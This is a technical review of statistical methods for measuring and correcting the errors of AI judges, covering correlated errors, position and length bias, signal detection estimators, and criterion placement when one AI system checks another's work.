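Studies show that AI judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The key was the majority label of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of the wrong labels on those items were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all items had that label in the key.

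Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With nine judges and an r of 0.39, this is 2.2. The figure for human annotators on the same items was 5.8, so people share errors too, but less. Some of the overlap may reflect items open to interpretation, because Kohli drew a third of the full set from the items on which people disagreed most.

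Correlated errors do not by themselves violate the Dawid–Skene model's assumption. Two annotators like judge A, whose errors are independent among good items and among bad items, still have an error correlation of 0.12 on balanced items, because both make most of their mistakes on bad ones. Kohli's second comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the assumption fails. Kohli simulated judges who had the same confusion matrices as the real ones at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, while the real judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene model and a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated votes, even with access to the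 correct answers.

Capable models from different companies also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on pairs of answers with known winners. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

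Errors were much less correlated (0.07) between these leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. The effective number measures how much averaging over judges reduces the noise in their average error rate, and does not predict the accuracy of a vote.

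Ignoring the overlap also makes small differences look certain. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether ten open-weight judges favored the reference answers. The result was significant in 79% of sets when each vote counted as a separate observation, but in only 52% when each pair counted as one.

A judge can also share errors with the system it is judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. A judge's false-alarm rate therefore depends on which model's answers it is judging, so one confusion matrix per judge is not enough. The paper recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it evaluates, using questions with known answers.

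### Quality as one judge sees it

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply a rater model to one AI judge at a time. Their graded response model gives each answer a quality θ on a continuous scale:

P(score k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β<sub>k</sub>)])

Here α is discrimination and the thresholds β<sub>k</sub> serve as criteria. Instead of several raters, the researchers used four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own α and thresholds, but all four share one θ for each answer. Seven models scored summaries, dialogues, chatbot replies and generated images.

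All four "raters" are the same model, so θ is quality as this model scores it, including any bias that stays the same when the wording changes. A judge can therefore very consistently measure something other than what people mean by quality. On images, 80% to 96% of the variation in estimated θ was signal rather than uncertainty in the estimate, yet the judges' scores for those images had almost no correlation with human scores. On text, the correlations were 0.2 to 0.5.

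The second stage of the diagnosis uses human ratings to try to separate two kinds of mismatch. The first is in the range of quality that the scale covers, which Choi and colleagues measure as the gap in θ between a typical answer with the top score and a typical answer with the bottom score. They divide the judge's gap by the human one. A ratio below 1 means that the scale covers a narrower range of quality for the judge than it does for people, and a ratio above 1 means that it covers a wider range. The second mismatch is an overall offset. If the ratio is near 1 but the judge's distribution of θ is far from the human one, they conclude that the judge is systematically lenient or strict.

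| Material | Ratio of judge's range to human range, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.96 to 2.29 |
| Dialogues (TopicalChat) | 1.71 to 3.19 |
| Chatbot replies (HelpSteer-2) | 0.99 to 1.86 |
| Generated images (VIEScore) | 0.86 to 4.40 |

Nearly all the ratios were above 1, so compressed ranges were rare. The ratio depended more on the material than on the model.

The test for an offset is less convincing. The model assumes that θ is centered on zero, so if the analyst fits the judge's and human scores separately, a judge that adds a point to every answer will mainly have lower thresholds, and its θ values will hardly change. This leniency appears in β, which Choi and colleagues chose not to compare because judges that never use some scores have fewer thresholds.

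### Human ratings as the anchor

Bridge, a method from Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, puts people and an AI judge in one model and treats the human standard as the reference. Each answer has a human score that nobody observes directly, and the judge's score follows from it:

judge's score = β × human score + γ<sub>1</sub>X<sub>1</sub> + γ<sub>2</sub>X<sub>2</sub> + …

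The X values are features of the answer, such as its length. A γ of zero means the feature affects the judge as much as it affects people. Humans and the judge have separate cut-offs for turning scores into ratings, so a judge can be more lenient overall without favoring any feature.

To fit the model, the researchers get the probability that the judge gives each rating, either from its output probabilities or by sampling its verdict 50 times. They convert these probabilities into a score, which for a yes-or-no verdict is the log odds of "yes". They then find the β, γ and human cut-offs that best predict a set of human ratings from the judge's scores and the features.

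They tested six judges on 2,780 rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots. On both datasets, all six judges were less favorable to longer answers than people were. The length coefficients ran from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges also gave more credit than people did for bold text and less for creative, engaging answers. The sizes of these coefficients are hard to compare between judges, because a judge that gives more extreme probabilities tends to have larger coefficients.

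A model without an anchor would miss overlapping biases like these. Pooling the six judges' verdicts with the Dawid–Skene model would have treated part of their shared preference for brevity as quality. But Bridge measures departures from human ratings, and it may be people who overvalue length. The estimates are also associations in existing data, so an omitted feature could distort them. When the researchers analyzed only technical questions on Chatbot Arena, they found no significant differences, although that sample was smaller.

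### When more than one label is defensible

Human labels are a weaker reference standard when an item has no single correct label. A comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another, even when the annotator must choose "yes" or "no". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare such forced choices with "response sets", in which the annotator marks every label that could reasonably apply.

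Suppose that, when asked whether a comment is toxic, 40% of annotators think only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think only "no" is, and 30% think both are. If the last group splits evenly, 55% answer "yes". The result would be the same if 55% accepted only "yes" and 45% only "no". A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic needs to distinguish these cases, because 70% of annotators consider "yes" reasonable in the first and 55% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't show which answers annotators consider reasonable unless the format has an option for every combination, such as a "maybe" that annotators must use when they think both answers are reasonable.

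How people and models break these ties is a response bias. If a judge finds the same labels reasonable as people do but resolves doubtful cases toward "yes" while people resolve them toward "no", comparing their forced choices counts the difference as error. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges selected using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh at detecting toxicity when judged by forced-choice agreement, but Mistral Small ranked first when judged by response sets.

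The 31% is an upper figure and rests partly on simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They varied this probability over the range they had measured in the models. The loss was larger when the probability was high. For some tasks and metrics, forced choices still led to the right judge. In these simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit.

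## Which estimators work, and when do they fail?

An analyst with an answer key and verdicts from both orders can calculate d' and b by hand. Other estimators suit other data, such as sparse verdicts from many judges or comparisons with no answer key, but they do not all estimate the same quantities.

| Estimator | What it recovers | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in a single order | Accuracy in that order | Answer key | Counts position bias as skill or as error |
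| Averaging both orders | Win rates in which neither side gains from position | Two calls per pair | Bias shrinks differences toward 50% |
| Probit d' and b | Discriminability and position bias | Both orders and an answer key | Perfect scores; pairs with different d' or b |
| Bradley–Terry with an order term | A score for each item and a b for each judge | A network of linked comparisons | Scores show what the judge prefers, which may not be quality |
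| Hierarchical Bayesian model | d' and b for many judges, with uncertainty | Several judges or groups of items | Pulls an unusual judge toward the others |
| Averaging answer probabilities | A graded preference for each pair | Access to the judge's probabilities | Reasoning before the verdict pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1 |

### Regression and hierarchical models

The tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) shows that d' and c are the coefficients of a probit regression. For answers judged one at a time, let s be +½ for a good answer and −½ for a bad one:

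P(accept) = Φ(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × s)

The slope β<sub>1</sub> is d' and the intercept β<sub>0</sub> is −c. For pairs, let s be +½ when the first answer is better and −½ when the second is. The intercept is then b, and the slope divided by √2 is d'.

The regression gives the same estimates as the formulas, but it also provides uncertainty intervals and can include other variables, such as the task. In the tutorial's example, one person classified 300 words as studied earlier or new. The estimated d' was 1.38, but even with 300 verdicts, the 95% interval ran from 1.07 to 1.68.

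A hierarchical model fits all the judges at once, assuming that their values of d' and c come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the same data. This pulls each judge's estimates toward the average, most strongly for extreme estimates and for judges with few verdicts. A judge with no false alarms gets a finite d' because the estimate also uses the other judges' data and the prior (the analyst's starting assumption about plausible values).

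A hierarchical model pulls each judge's estimated bias toward the group average, which helps when the judges resemble one another. If one judge in ten has a strong position bias and few verdicts, the estimate will understate that bias. With only three judges, the variation between judges is hard to estimate, so the prior largely determines how strong the pull is.

### Bradley–Terry with an order term

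A Bradley–Terry model scores items from paired comparisons and needs no answer key, because each item meets several others. Davidson and Beaver added an order effect in 1977, and *DIAL* estimates one for each AI judge. A judge's log odds of preferring item i to item j are:

s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub> + b, if i comes first

s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub> − b, if i comes second

This b is in log odds, so it is larger than the probit b for the same verdicts. For the biased judge in the earlier examples, who picks the first answer 95% of the time when it is better and 45% of the time when it is worse, b is 1.37 in log odds and 0.76 in probit units.

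The data can separate b from the scores only if the comparisons link all the items and include at least one loop, a path from item to item that returns to its start, with a nonzero total. Each step in a loop counts as +1 if it leaves the item shown first and −1 if it leaves the item shown second.

Showing one pair in both orders gives a loop with a total of 2, so a single swapped pair is enough in principle. A triangle of three items also works without any swapping, because three steps of +1 or −1 cannot add up to zero. But if an evaluator only compares new systems with old ones and always shows the new system first, every loop alternates between +1 and −1 and totals zero. A bonus for the first slot would then produce the same verdicts as a higher score for every new system, and more comparisons of this kind could not distinguish the two.

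Relying on triangles is riskier than swapping because the model assumes a single ranking and a single b, so it attributes any circular preference to position. If a judge uses several rankings, as Chawla and colleagues argue, their effect could look like position bias in a design without swaps.

### How DIAL performed

*DIAL* collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on answers from up to 20 AI systems, showing the answers in both orders. One test used five order-sensitive judges, kept the swapped order for only 5% of comparisons, and measured how well each method predicted unseen human preferences. A model that pooled the judges and ignored order did markedly worse than it did with balanced orders. Adding eight artificial judges that responded only to position made it worse still, and also harmed a version of DIAL without the order term. The full version of DIAL stayed stable on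 all three datasets.

This was an easy test for DIAL because the artificial judges had exactly the kind of bias that the model assumes. The test also used badly unbalanced data. An evaluator who shows every pair in both orders has less to gain from DIAL, because averaging the orders already gives each pair the right winner under this model.

Averaging probabilities distorts the size of a preference. For the biased judge, averaging the probabilities of picking the better answer (95% and 55%) gives 75%, while averaging their log odds removes the bias b and gives 83%. The averaged probabilities also don't exactly fit any set of Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose three items have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and b is 2. The averaged win rate for items one point apart is 61%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to that rate would predict 71% for items two points apart, but the actual average is 74%. The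 error here is small, and *DIAL* acknowledges that averaging can work well as an approximation.

The scores still describe what the judges prefer, so DIAL has a second stage that uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' consensus. With 20 systems, using human data alone requires estimating 19 independent scores. If the consensus is correct except for its scale, adjusting it requires estimating only one number, and the expected excess error in large samples is one-nineteenth as large. If the consensus is wrong in other ways, rescaling cannot correct it, however many human labels are used. DIAL therefore chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weighting would predict a held-out human comparison.

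*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends Bradley–Terry by giving each judge its own discrimination parameter. In the paper's simulations, a model that treated all judges as equally discriminating gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true scores less and less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. Intervals from the judge-aware model contained the true scores close to 95% of the time. Because that model has no term for presentation order, however, it would probably assign low discrimination to a judge with strong position bias, even if every pair appeared in both orders.

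### BayesJudge and its flip counts

*BayesJudge* combines human labels with AI verdicts that may be ties. Each pair has a preference θ for answer A over answer B and a tie tendency τ, and each AI judge has a position bias β. When A is first, the probabilities of "A", "tie" and "B" are proportional to:

e<sup>θ + β</sup>, e<sup>τ</sup>, e<sup>−θ − β</sup>

When B is first, only the sign of β changes. The likelihood of a swapped pair is the product of the probabilities of its two verdicts. The log odds of "A" against "B" are 2θ + 2β in one order and 2θ − 2β in the other, so adding them isolates θ and subtracting them isolates β. The tie tendency cancels out of these log odds, and it can be estimated only if people or judges can declare ties, because forced-choice data are equally consistent with many different tie rates.

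Under the model, the probability of a flip in which the judge picks the first slot twice, divided by the probability of one in which it picks the second slot twice, is e<sup>4β</sup> on any pair, whatever θ and τ are. A quick estimate of β is therefore a quarter of the natural logarithm of the ratio of first-slot flips to second-slot flips. The table compares this estimate with the published ones for three judges on SummEval.

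| Judge | Published β | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other changed verdicts | β from the flip counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −1.67 |

All three judges favor the answer in the second slot. When two answers are equally good, a β of −0.57 means the judge picks the second about 3 times as often as the first, and a β of −2.35 means about 110 times as often. The quick estimate agrees closely with the published one for GPT-4o-mini. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the quick estimate depends on a single first-slot pair, so neither estimate is precise, though the bias is clearly very strong.

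DeepSeek's flip counts, 68 to 38, suggest a small position bias, although *BayesJudge* describes the model as effectively free of it because the plausible range for its β includes zero. If DeepSeek favored neither slot and the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.5% of the time. Pairs of summaries of the same article may not be independent, so the evidence may be somewhat weaker than this figure implies.

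In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, BayesJudge estimated a position bias (β) of 0.01 for an unbiased judge and 1.40 for one made to favor the first slot. Leaving out the position term made its predictions of new data much worse, while leaving out the differences between human raters hardly affected them.

On real data, the model's main weakness is that it includes only one AI bias, position. It treats the rest of an AI judge's preference as information about the true verdict, which affects how it assesses people. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised the model's accuracy in predicting experts' labels from 43.7% to 65.3% but lowered its accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' labels from 68.9% to 42.3%. The researchers attribute this to a shift toward the experts' idea of quality. The model would also favor any group that shared the AI judge's other biases.

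### Averaging probabilities instead of verdicts

Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of winning when A is first and a 40% chance when A is second. The judge's most likely verdict favors the first answer both times, so it flips from A to B when the order is swapped. Averaging the two probabilities gives A a 65% chance and makes it the winner.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested this idea in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs from RewardBench in both orders, with ties allowed. Taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7%, with a tie counted as half correct. Combining the probabilities first and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. Many of the verdicts that flipped with the order had therefore contained a usable preference.

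Across four judges and several formats, the average of the judge's probability distribution over verdicts was more accurate than its most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. The gain can be very small for a strong judge. When GPT-4o reasoned before making a forced choice between RewardBench answers, using the average raised its accuracy only from 88.4% to 88.6%.

Reasoning makes the probabilities less informative because the verdict is usually fixed before the model states it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict distribution was 0.002 with reasoning and 0.065 without it. But leaving out the reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy in forced choices from 74.2% to 68.6%, even with averaged probabilities.

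An analyst can estimate b from the same probabilities, but not by averaging them. A's log odds are 2.20 when it is first and −0.41 when it is second. Half their sum, 0.90, is the preference for A, and half their difference, 1.30, is b, the bias toward the first slot. If the reported probabilities are stable when the same call is repeated, the analyst can calculate b for each pair and check whether it is constant.

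### Why order can be separated but length may not be

An evaluator can show the same answer first or second, but usually cannot change its length without changing the answer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that this difference limits what an evaluator can learn from comparisons. Suppose a judge's verdicts depend on quality plus a bonus for length. A long answer with a quality of 1 and a bonus of 1 wins as often as one with a quality of 2 and no bonus. If every answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length, changing the qualities of the longer answers can offset any change in the bonus.

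More data of the same kind cannot separate a length bonus from quality. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing the assumed length bonus and refitting the qualities never changed the fit, even with up to 26 times as many comparisons. A Bayesian model will still report a length bonus, but the prior determines its value. The usual prior assumes that length is unrelated to quality, so the model attributes to bias whatever part of an answer's success correlates with its length.

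The researchers designed their main experiment so that this assumption was true. They built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, and padded some answers with extra words that added no information, regardless of the answers' accuracy. Exactly five answers in each set were entirely correct. The researchers measured top-five recall, the share of those five that appeared among the five answers ranked highest from the judge's verdicts.

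For five judges that favored elaboration, average recall was 0.61 both with a simple model and after a majority vote over swapped orders. Adjusting the scores for length raised it to 0.85, as did using a model with terms for both elaboration and order. The simple model already used every pair in both orders, so swapping had little position bias left to remove. The result therefore shows that swapping does not correct a preference for elaboration, but it is not evidence that swapping fails to correct position bias.

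The correction did little for most other judges. Seven stronger models had perfect recall without it, and recall for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.93 to 0.87. The gains were statistically significant for only two of the five biased judges, partly because the others had as few as three sets of answers.

A separate check used LLMBar, whose harder pairs contain a worse answer that looks attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although human annotators labeled it better only 13% of the time. Correcting for length and formatting raised agreement with the human labels from 0.58 to 0.86. On ordinary pairs, where length was a fair guide to quality, agreement barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.93.

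The LLMBar correction was learned from human labels, which provided information that comparisons lack. Without labels, correcting for length can make results worse. On SummEval, where longer summaries tended to be better, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

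To separate a length bonus from quality, an evaluator can write each answer in a short and a long version and require the model to give both the same quality. Comparing the versions then measures the length bonus directly. This works only if the extra words add nothing of value, which the evaluator has to ensure.

Another way to decide whether to use the correction is to label a few pairs and check that the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten labeled pairs, this rule never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. Those trials came from only 60 sets of answers, so the estimated upper limit on the share of sets with such a failure is 6%. The rule also missed many helpful corrections, allowing only 34% of them with ten labels and 59% with forty.

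### Perfect scores and sample size

The half-trial fix for perfect scores, also called the log-linear correction, replaces hits/N with (hits + 0.5)/(N + 1). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people could recognize AI teammates, applied it to rates of 0 or 1.

The corrected value depends on the number of trials:

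| Hits | Corrected rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 97.6% | 1.98 |
| 200 of 200 | 99.8% | 2.81 |

If each judge also saw as many bad answers as good ones and made no false alarms, their d' values would be 3.96 and 5.62, a difference that comes entirely from the sample sizes. Both judges may be equally good, or the first may be much worse, because a judge with a true hit rate of 86% would get 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time. Judges with perfect scores should therefore be compared on the same number of items, preferably harder ones on which the judges make some errors.

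At the other extreme, a judge may give nearly the same response to everything. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models to tell AI-written texts from human ones and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The criterion, c, moved in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model's answers were almost all identical whichever share the prompt stated, so c did not move. In such cases, the stated share may still have changed how much evidence the model required.

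### Mixing easy and hard pairs

Pooling pairs of different difficulty distorts both d' and b. Suppose a judge has a b of 0.76 on every pair, and a d' of 3 on the easy half and 0.5 on the hard half.

| Pairs | Picks first when it is better | Picks first when it is worse | d' | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.8% | 8.7% | 3.00 | 0.76 |
| Hard | 86.7% | 65.8% | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Pooled | 93.3% | 37.2% | 1.29 | 0.59 |

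The pooled d' is well below the average of 1.75, and the pooled b is below the value shared by every pair. This happens because z is a nonlinear function of the percentage, so converting an average percentage to z gives a different result from averaging the z values. A change in the mix of pairs can therefore look like a change in the judge's bias. Estimating the two groups separately avoids this problem, as does using a model that gives each answer its own score.

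### Two verdicts on one pair

Showing 200 pairs in both orders gives 400 verdicts, but the two verdicts on a pair are not independent, because some features of the answers mislead the judge in either order.

If all the noise in the unbiased judge with 81% accuracy comes from the answers, its second verdict on a pair always agrees with the first and adds no information about accuracy. The standard error, based on 200 pairs, is 2.8 percentage points, but an analyst who counted 400 independent verdicts would report 2.0. Treating the verdicts as independent would, however, make b look more uncertain than it is, because the two verdicts always agree and the imbalance between the slots is therefore zero in every sample.

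The remedy for both is to resample whole pairs, keeping the two orders together, and recalculate d' and b each time. If several pairs share a prompt, the analyst should resample prompts instead. *DIAL* uses intervals that allow for related verdicts. Their coverage stayed close to the intended level in a simulation where a judge's verdicts on the same pair of systems were more alike than *DIAL*'s model assumed.

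### Correcting an observed pass rate

When judges assess answers one at a time, H and F can also correct a system's pass rate. If a share θ of the answers is good, the judge accepts a share p = θH + (1 − θ)F. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect tests:

θ = (p − F) / (H − F)

Judge A accepts 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If it accepts 65% of a system's answers, the corrected share of good answers is (0.65 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 50%.

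The correction also magnifies uncertainty, because it divides any error in p or F by H − F. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an interval that includes the uncertainty in H and F as well as in p. In its basic form, with n test answers and labeled sets of m<sub>good</sub> and m<sub>bad</sub> answers, the standard error is:

√[p(1 − p)/n + θ²H(1 − H)/m<sub>good</sub> + (1 − θ)²F(1 − F)/m<sub>bad</sub>] / (H − F)

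With 1,000 test answers and 100 labeled answers of each kind, judge A's corrected rate is 50% plus or minus 13 points. The uncorrected rate of 65% has a margin of 3 points, but it is centered on the wrong value. The labeled bad answers contribute nearly three times as much variance as the labeled good ones, so the evaluator should label more bad answers than good ones. The paper proposes labeling about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

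A poorly placed criterion makes the correction less precise even if discriminability is unchanged. H − F is 0.50 for judge A and 0.56 for an unbiased judge with the same d' of 1.53. A judge with that d' who accepts only 1% of bad answers and 21% of good ones has an H − F of 0.20, so the correction makes any error in p five times as large. If H and F are equal, the formula has no solution, because the pass rate then doesn't depend on how many answers are good.

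### When the rates do not transfer

The correction remains valid when the share of good answers changes, provided that the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F stay the same. H and F may change if the new answers are harder to assess, come from a different system, or are judged with a different prompt. In *Represented but misread*, changing only the share of AI texts stated in the prompt moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, which is enough to make H and F from the old prompt useless with the new one.

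In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that a judge's H − F can differ greatly between the systems it judges. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, H − F was 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the values were closer, at 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, correcting both systems' scores with the judge's rates on one system's answers led to a confident conclusion that the better system was worse.

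For example, suppose system X is right 50% of the time and system Y 45%. The judge has judge A's rates, except that it accepts 60% of Y's wrong answers because they are more persuasive. It passes 65% of X's answers and 73.5% of Y's. Correcting both with the rates measured on X gives 50% and 67%. The correction divides the gap by 0.5, so it doubles Y's false lead from 8.5 points to 17.

The safest remedy is to label some answers from each system. An evaluator can then measure H and F separately or use a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

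estimate = human pass rate on the labeled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test answers − judge's pass rate on the labeled answers)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human ones. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the human pass rate. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable as the judge got worse, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator became unstable.

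Unlike Rogan–Gladen, PPI++ needs the labeled and test answers to have a similar share of good answers. Suppose half of the labeled answers are good but 80% of the test answers are, and Judge A passes 65% of the labeled answers and 80% of the test answers. With a λ of 0.5, PPI++ estimates that 57.5% of the test answers are good, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 80%. Rogan–Gladen therefore suits a labeled set that an evaluator deliberately balanced, while PPI++ suits a random sample of each system's answers.

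Fiedler recommends reporting H − F for each system and an interval for the difference between systems. If that interval excludes zero, the evaluator should not use the same rates for both systems. An interval that includes zero is not enough to justify shared rates, because a small labeled set may miss a difference that matters.

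## What does the separation change when one AI system oversees another?

When one AI system checks another's work, whoever runs the judge can move a misplaced criterion by rewording the instructions or changing the score at which an output fails. If the judge can't tell flawed work from sound work, no criterion gives good results, and they need a better judge, more evidence or an easier question.

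### Where the criterion should be

Let flawed work be the target, so that a hit is a rejected flaw and a false alarm is a rejected sound output. A positive c then means that the judge leans toward acceptance. Suppose a share π of the outputs is flawed and correct verdicts cost nothing. Rejecting an output is the cheaper choice when the judge's evidence is more than β times as likely to come from flawed work as from sound work, where:

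β = [(1 − π) / π] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With two bell curves of equal spread, centered d'/2 on either side of the midpoint, evidence at a distance x above the midpoint is e<sup>d'x</sup> times as likely to come from flawed work. Setting this ratio equal to β and solving for x gives the best criterion:

c = ln(β) / d'

Suppose one output in 100 is flawed, a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the judge has a d' of 2. Then β is 99/50, or 1.98, and the best c is ln(1.98)/2, or 0.34. The judge catches 75% of the flaws and rejects 9% of the sound work. Only 8% of its rejections are correct, because sound outputs are 99 times as common as flawed ones. A supervisor who saw 12 sound outputs rejected for every flaw caught might conclude that the judge was too strict, but any looser criterion would increase the expected harm.

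The table gives the total cost of errors per 10,000 outputs, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50.

| Judge | d' | c | Flaws caught | Sound work rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, everything accepted | n/a | n/a | 0% | 0% | 5,000 |
| Best criterion | 2 | 0.34 | 75% | 9% | 2,170 |
| Unbiased criterion | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 2,360 |
| Very strict criterion | 2 | −1 | 98% | 50% | 5,060 |
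| Weak judge, best criterion | 0.5 | 1.37 | 13% | 5% | 4,860 |
| Strong judge, best criterion | 3 | 0.23 | 90% | 4% | 920 |

Using the very strict judge leads to a slightly higher loss than using no judge, and moving its criterion would cut that loss by more than half. The weak judge already has its best possible criterion but still reduces the loss very little.

The best criterion also depends on how often the system under review produces flawed outputs. If one output in ten were flawed, the best c for a d' of 2 would be −0.86, even though it would reject 44% of the sound outputs. The people running a judge rarely know exactly how common flaws are or how much harm a miss does, but they can use rough estimates to tell when a criterion is far from the best one.

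### When a fuller account makes a judge stricter

For *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues wrote 19 tasks in which an assistant recommends a restaurant that must meet several requirements. The judge sees the request, the candidates, excerpts from customer reviews and the recommendation, and accepts or rejects it. The recommended restaurant either meets every requirement or violates exactly one, and the judge is always shown the excerpt that reveals the violation. In one task, the user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The flawed recommendation is an expensive restaurant where a reviewer complains about an $80 meal.

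The researchers varied the assistant's explanation of its choice. The judge saw no explanation, a four-step summary, a walk through each requirement, or a longer version in which the assistant also claimed to have re-examined the requirement that the flawed recommendation violates. In half of the trials, each excerpt included the name of the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, producing 4,551 usable verdicts.

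The judges rejected 99.3% of the flawed recommendations when there was no account and 100% when they saw the longest one. In 98% of these rejections, they named the requirement that the restaurant really violated. But three of the five judges also rejected far more sound recommendations as the account grew:

| False-alarm rate | No account, no names | Longest account, no names | No account, names | Longest account, names |
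|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed less. Without names, their false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

Naming the restaurants cut false alarms by 21 to 32 points for the three susceptible judges when they saw the longest account. Without names, about 60% of the reasons judges gave for false alarms were that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding names eliminated that reason. In about half of the remaining false alarms, judges treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

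This shift is the opposite of the one in JUPE, where explanations that supported an answer made most judges more lenient. Chen and colleagues suggest that a longer account contains more claims to check, and their instructions told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and to verify its claims. They also argue that the claims of checking matter more than the length, partly because Qwen rejected sound work slightly more often with the second-longest account (98%) than with the longest (96%). That difference is one verdict out of 57, so it's weak support.

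The detailed account eliminated a 1.4% miss rate but added 21 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. The researchers estimate that this tradeoff is worthwhile only if a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, assuming half of the work is flawed. If one output in 100 were flawed, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful. The researchers recommend labeling evidence with what it describes and, for susceptible judges, removing or shortening the account before the judge sees it.

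### Did only the criterion move?

Chen and colleagues attribute the whole loss of accuracy to the criterion. Their data can't show this for Qwen, because the model caught every flaw both with and without an account. Any value of d' for Qwen therefore depends on an assumption about how often it would miss a flaw in a larger sample.

If Qwen's true hit rate was 99% in both conditions, the rise in false alarms from 58% to 96% lowers d' from 2.1 to 0.6. The paper's half-trial correction turns 57 hits out of 57 into a rate of 99.1%, which gives almost the same result. With that correction, the formulas reproduce Qwen's published criteria of −1.29 and −2.05 and imply that d' fell from 2.2 to 0.7, although the paper describes d' as not collapsing.

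The fall in d' may not be real. If the hit rate rose from 99% to 99.995%, d' stayed at 2.1 and only the criterion moved. That would be one miss in about 18,000 flaws, and 57 trials are too few to distinguish it from one miss in 100. They are also too few to rule out a hit rate of 95%, which would put d' near zero with the longest account.

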